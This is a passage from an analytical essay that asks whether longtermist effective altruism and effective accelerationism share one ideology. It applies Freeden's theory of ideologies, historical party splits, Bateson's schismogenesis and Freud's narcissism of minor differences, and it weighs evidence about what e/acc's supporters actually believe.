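These claims are largely true if "EA" means longtermists who want AI slowed down. It is more doubtful that they show the movements can't share an ideology, because people who share one can also break away from each other, disagree and fight. Whether they show this depends on what counts as a single ideology.

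### Contrary answers

Neill, in *Political Ideologies*, considers Michael Freeden's account of ideologies by far the most important. Freeden, a political theorist at Oxford, describes an ideology in *Political Philosophy and Ideology* (2018) as a cluster of concepts that get their meaning from one another. Liberals, for instance, connect liberty with individuality and human development. Someone who connects liberty with the right to accumulate unlimited property uses the same word but has a noticeably different outlook.

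Freeden sorts the concepts by how much an ideology depends on them. Core concepts are essential, adjacent ones fill in the details, and peripheral ones matter only to some versions or in some circumstances. In Neill's example, equality and community are core concepts of socialism, class is often important but less crucial, and economic efficiency is peripheral.

Times Higher Education's *Rooms with shifting views* (1998), a review of Freeden's main book, explains one of his favourite comparisons, of concepts to furniture. A kitchen has a sink and a bedroom has somewhere to sleep, but people can add things and move them around. The reviewer asks what to call a room whose owner sleeps in an armchair and has put a cooker and sink where the bed used to be.

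Freeden developed this scheme mainly for large ideologies such as liberalism and socialism, so extending it to longtermism and e/acc is an experiment. One plausible arrangement of the furniture is this:

| Concept | For most longtermists | For e/acc's founders |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare | Core: the reason other things matter | Adjacent: a likely result of growth |
| Growth of civilisation | Adjacent: good if people's lives are good | Core |
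| Market competition | Adjacent: usually helpful, but not for AGI | Core: how a civilisation adapts |
| Existential risk | Core: mainly extinction | Adjacent: mainly stagnation |
| Consciousness | Core: welfare depends on it | Core for swarthy, but a product of intelligence in the July 2022 notes |

The two groups share many concepts but differ in which ones they treat as central. This weakens any argument for a shared ideology that relies on shared words, since "existential risk" means something different when welfare is the central concept.

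However, Freeden's own example of liberalism also weakens the argument from contrary answers. He writes that liberals have diverged for well over a century over how much weight to give markets or welfare, but he still counts both kinds as liberals because they share a core. Verdon and MacAskill's disagreement about markets and welfare is therefore not enough by itself to put them in separate ideologies.

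To share an ideology, the two movements would need a common core, and the best candidate is the hope for a vast civilisation that spreads beyond Earth. Verdon wants this civilisation because he thinks growth itself is good, while MacAskill wants it only if its people are well-off, so wellbeing is the more basic value for him. By Freeden's standard, that makes the movements' ideologies closely related but separate. Swarthy is harder to place, having wanted growth for the sake of consciousness, a reason that a longtermist could also give.

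Critics have found hidden agreement between accelerationists and their opponents before. Noys discusses a 2022 book in which Harrison Fluss and Landon Frim argued that the earlier accelerationists and ecological thinkers such as Bruno Latour both relied on myth, although one side celebrated technology and the other the Earth. Noys agrees that the accelerationists' love of technology was mostly an inversion of other people's fear of it. This kind of argument is easy to make when the shared premise is vague, and most political movements rely on some sort of myth. Torres's claim that longtermists and e/acc's founders both want to settle the galaxy is much more specific, so it is better evidence of a shared ideology.

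### Formed in opposition

Conservatism shows that people can build a separate ideology by opposing someone else's. According to Neill, conservatives develop their ideas against whichever progressive movement threatens them most. In the mid-nineteenth century, British conservatives answered liberal demands for the vote by defending the aristocracy. By the early twentieth, they were answering socialists by praising private property for everyone. They often misread their opponents, deliberately or not.

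Despite these changes, Neill finds two core ideas in conservatism. Conservatives want to manage change cautiously, and they think society rests on forces outside human control, such as God, biology or the natural order. E/acc's founders believe in a "will of the universe", which resembles the second idea, but they reject managing change cautiously.

If e/acc also has a core of its own, that core should still make sense after every reference to EA is deleted from the founding texts. Beff and bayeslord's July 2022 notes would remain almost intact. They would lose the remark about EA's "anti-AGI factions" but keep Land's idea of capitalism as an intelligence, the argument from thermodynamics, and the case for markets. Swarthy's newsletter would lose its warning against confusing e/acc with EA but keep technocapital, the singularity and the light of consciousness. The joke in e/acc's name would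 be lost because it depends on the reference to EA.

Removing Land, thermodynamics and markets instead would do much more damage. The founders would still tell people to look for the actions with the highest impact and still dislike guilt and gatekeepers, but they would have no account of what those actions should affect.

Deleting EA's name doesn't remove its influence. Without Bostrom's paper on dangerous technologies, the founders might have cared less about world government. But Hayek and Land had already made the arguments against planners, and EA only gave the founders a reason to repeat them in 2022.

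Rivals can also influence each other. López (2026), in *British Liberalism and Conservatism as Ideological Mirrors*, follows the idea of free trade as it moved between the two traditions and finds that both changed. There is little sign of such mutual influence between EA and e/acc. Effective altruists had their main doctrines before e/acc existed, and their definition of doing good does not mention it. Having to defend themselves against accelerationists has so far affected how they present their ideas more than the ideas themselves.

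The deletion test counts strongly against the view that e/acc is just the reverse of EA. It counts less against Torres, who traces both movements to older ones. With EA deleted, the notes still contain the plan to move consciousness out of biology and spread it to the stars, and Torres could point out that this plan comes from those older movements.

With that plan deleted too, the remaining text is about competition, growth and the dangers of central control. Xenogothic, a blogger from the older accelerationist scene, would say this was all e/acc ever amounted to, and complains that its supporters dropped the wish to get beyond capitalism and don't try to distinguish their idea of progress from capitalist development. Land doesn't share that wish either, but he does think capitalism will leave humanity behind, a prospect few investors would advertise. Noys points to another borrowing, this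 time from science fiction, which the founders inverted as they had philosophy. In William Gibson's cyberpunk novels, corporations that have become living beings are part of a nightmare, but e/acc's supporters present them as a promise.

A narrow set of ideas like this often depends on a larger ideology. In *Is Nationalism a Distinct Ideology?*, Freeden (1998) considers whether nationalism is "thin-centred", meaning that its core is too small to answer most political questions. He concludes that nationalisms are easier to understand as embellishments of host ideologies, such as liberalism, conservatism or fascism. E/acc's founders likewise say little about schools or pensions, and a supporter who needs a view on them will probably take it from some form of free-market politics. EA is similarly thin, since two members can agree about bednets and vote for different parties. If both movements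 are thin, some of the differences between them may come from their host ideologies.

### Incompatible actions

Russian Marxists shared a written doctrine and still became deadly enemies. In 1903, delegates of the Russian Social Democratic Labour Party met in Brussels and then London. They adopted a programme almost unanimously but then split over who could be a member. Lenin wanted to admit only people who took part in a party organisation, while Julius Martov would also accept those who regularly helped under its direction. Lenin's faction became known as the Bolsheviks and Martov's as the Mensheviks.

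The Bolsheviks and Mensheviks both kept the 1903 programme through the revolution of 1917, but by then they disagreed about how fast to move toward socialism. Most Mensheviks thought Russia was too poor for socialism and needed a period of capitalism and democracy first. Lenin wanted to take power immediately, and did. Within a few years the Bolsheviks had jailed or driven abroad most of the leading Mensheviks.

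Neill lists five ideas at the core of socialism: the importance of community, human flourishing, creative work, equality, and the belief that history can lead to a free society. The Bolsheviks and Mensheviks held all five. Neill notes that socialists have argued "vituperatively" over whether equality requires a revolution and how much democracy it needs, two of the questions these factions fought over.

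Hostility and incompatible plans don't prove that two groups have different ideologies. Two doctors who both want a patient to live may recommend opposite treatments because they disagree about the diagnosis. Longtermists and accelerationists could be in the same position if they disagreed only about how dangerous AI is, but they also disagree about whether to trust governments with AI.

People with different ideologies can also favour the same policy. Some of Trump's most loyal supporters and many longtermists want the government to check powerful AI models before release, though they would agree on little else. Whether two groups favour the same policy is therefore a poor guide to whether they share an ideology.

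The Russian comparison is limited because the Bolsheviks and Mensheviks had voted for the same programme, which anyone could read to check what they shared. Longtermists and e/acc's founders have never adopted a common text, so Torres has to piece the shared doctrine together from separate books, posts and interviews. The split of 1903 shows that a quarrel as bitter as this one could take place within a single ideology, but it gives no reason to think that this one does.

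### Why neighbours quarrel

If the movements do have so much in common, their hostility needs an explanation. Two older theories offer one, but both long predate the movements, so applying them here takes some guesswork.

The anthropologist Gregory Bateson studied the Iatmul people of New Guinea and came to think that groups can grow apart because each keeps reacting to the other, a process he called schismogenesis. Thomassen (2016), in *Schismogenesis and schismogenetic processes Gregory Bateson reconsidered*, writes that Bateson's 1935 article on schismogenesis had little effect, and that his book *Naven*, published a year later, reached few readers. More people learned of the idea after Bateson (1972) reprinted the article in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*. In a passage from *Naven* reproduced on the web page *bateson quotes*, he defines schismogenesis as a process in which people's norms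 of behaviour grow further apart as they keep dealing with each other.

This is positive feedback again, the mechanism Land saw in capitalism. Bateson distinguished two forms. In symmetrical schismogenesis, each side responds with more of the same, as when one man's boast provokes a bigger one. In complementary schismogenesis, the two sides behave differently but still intensify each other's behavior, as when one group obeys another's orders and its obedience encourages more orders.

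If schismogenesis were at work, e/acc's supporters and AI safety advocates should have become more extreme in response to each other. There is some evidence of this in The New Atlantis. In March 2023, more than a thousand people, including prominent AI researchers, signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on the most powerful models for at least six months. Effective accelerationists found such fear among their colleagues strange and disheartening, and urged them to be bolder. That same month, the musician Grimes told e/acc's founders in an audio chat, "You are freaking people out," and said they were causing people at nonprofits to panic and call for regulation. If she was right, the founders were helping to produce the calls for regulation that they opposed. Verdon's later account of choosing the "antipodal point" to AI safety also fits, since he based his position on where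 his opponents stood.

The dates fit Bateson's theory less well when it is applied to doctrine. Beff and bayeslord published their main ideas in July 2022, before ChatGPT, the pause letter or most of the public quarrel. Since then Verdon has become a little more moderate about decentralisation, whereas schismogenesis should have done the opposite. The months of late-night talks before the name appeared could have pushed the founders' ideas away from EA's, but no record is detailed enough to show it. The theory therefore explains the insults better than the philosophy, as one might expect, since Bateson defined schismogenesis in terms of behaviour.

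Bateson also thought that a nation in a symmetrical rivalry relaxes when its opponent looks weak, whereas one in a complementary relationship presses on in the hope of conquest. EA looked much weaker after FTX collapsed in November 2022, and e/acc's attacks continued into 2023, which might suggest the complementary form. But AI safety was winning public support in those same months, so e/acc's founders may have thought their opponents were getting stronger.

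Sigmund Freud observed that neighbouring and related communities, such as the English and the Scots, constantly feud with and ridicule each other. In *Civilization and Its Discontents* (1930), he calls this the narcissism of minor differences, also translated as "small differences". According to the encyclopedia entry *Narcissism of Minor Differences*, he had noticed such feuds before but gave the idea its full meaning only in this book. He thought that a group can easily unite in love if there are outsiders left to receive its aggression.

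This describes the beginning of e/acc well. Its founders bonded over "ripping on EAs", who worked in the same industry and read many of the same blogs. Buse compares Freud's passage with an earlier complaint by a writer named Jones about how touchy Canadians were about being mistaken for Americans. Swarthy's insistence on the first day that e/acc wasn't EA is similar, since people rarely bother to deny a resemblance that nobody could see.

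Freud admitted that "the narcissism of minor differences" was "a name which does not do much to explain it". A simpler explanation for the hostility is that engineers argue with the people they meet. Amish farmers disagree with e/acc far more than effective altruists do, but an AI engineer in San Francisco was likely to know several effective altruists and no Amish farmers.

The theory also doesn't show that the differences are minor. People feud over large differences too, and it would be circular to infer from the ridicule that two groups are alike and then explain the ridicule by their likeness. Freud considered such feuds a "relatively harmless" outlet for aggression, but if longtermists are right about AI, the dispute over whether to slow it down is neither minor nor harmless.

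### Whether supporters hold the founders' philosophy

The comparison so far has been between e/acc's founders and prominent longtermists. Many people who put "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles may never have compared the two movements. Nadia Asparouhova, who wrote the New Atlantis essay, argues that the dispute with EA and AI safety can't explain why e/acc suddenly became popular, since many people who adopted it don't work on AI.

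She thinks they were reacting to a much wider hostility to technology. In the early 2010s the public mostly admired technology companies. Then critics protested over rising rents in San Francisco, complained that social media was making people lonely, and, after the 2016 election, accused the companies of helping to elect Trump. People in the industry had thought they were improving the world, and many lost their confidence. Some apologised for the harm they had done. Others turned to the New Right, to San Francisco politics, or to "progress studies", which looks at how societies become richer and more inventive.

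E/acc offered engineers a way to feel proud again. Beff recalled that engineers in big companies were depressed because "the whole system tells them that they are bad", and he wanted an ideology in which engineers and builders were the heroes. He had left a job at one of these companies in disgust, moved back in with his parents and borrowed money to buy $100,000 worth of computer chips before founding his own company. Asparouhova describes e/acc as a "cultural mirror" with no agenda of its own, and Beff calls it a "meta philosophy".

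She also cites the historian of technology Carlota Perez, whose work suggests that inventors usually promote a new technology long before the public starts to worry about it. With AI, some of the inventors were among the first to worry. This helps explain why e/acc's supporters aimed so much of their anger at colleagues. They were used to criticism from outside the industry but expected other engineers to support them.

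Asparouhova's explanation is plausible, though she is sympathetic to e/acc and relies more on anecdotes than on evidence about its followers. It fits the timing, since the label spread in 2023, when start-up funding had fallen and morale in the industry was low. It fits less well with the founders' late-night conversations, in which they often attacked EA. The founders and their later followers may have had different motives.

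In *E/acc rising*, Michelle Santiago Cortés also treats e/acc largely as a way for people to describe themselves. She counts at least seven sub-labels within it and quotes a Twitter user who called them "pronouns for tech people". The engineer Daniel Bashir told her that the people who felt most aligned with the movement strongly identified as founders or "builders". Ruby Justice Thelot, who teaches design and media theory, thought such labels let people say they were doing something good and had a common enemy. That enemy could be a doomer, a regulator or a hostile journalist, and not necessarily an effective altruist.

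The investor Garry Tan supports e/acc, but his view of it is far from its founders'. Xenogothic quotes his reply to a video that grouped e/acc with older kinds of accelerationism. Tan called himself a moderate Democrat, said that e/acc was nonpartisan, and gave its aim as "as much human abundance as possible". That aim is much closer to improving welfare than to Verdon's goal of using more energy, and an effective altruist could agree with it while disagreeing about how to achieve it.

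The only figures Asparouhova gives on supporters' politics come from an informal Twitter poll, in which effective accelerationists split roughly evenly between left and right. She thinks the result may mean something because the movement was so small and close-knit, but she doesn't say how many people voted. Even a random sample of 100 would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and this sample wasn't random, since anyone who saw the poll could answer, including people who had come to make fun of it. The poll also predates Andreessen's support for Trump and the government's campaign against effective altruists, so it is weak evidence about supporters in 2026. Torres thinks e/acc leans right.

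Even a perfect poll on this question wouldn't show whether supporters accept the founders' philosophy, because socialists and libertarians alike could believe in the will of the universe or find it silly. An even split would suggest that people can attach e/acc to different ideologies, as they do with nationalism.

Freeden has come to doubt that labels reveal much about beliefs. In *Ideology* (2023), he argues that ideologies are now "in pieces". People pick up ideas from short posts, the old cores no longer hold them together, and the same fragment can turn up on opposite sides of politics. He compares asking how many tweets make an ideology to the old puzzle of how many grains of sand make a heap. He wants researchers to keep sampling what people say rather than decide in advance which ideas belong together.

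Researchers can do some of this for EA, because its members have for years answered detailed surveys about their priorities. A similar survey of e/acc's supporters could ask whether they have read the founders' notes, whether they would accept slower growth if it made people happier, and whether they would still want AI quickly if they thought it had a one-in-five chance of killing everyone. Their answers would show much more about what they share with longtermists than their opinion of effective altruists does.
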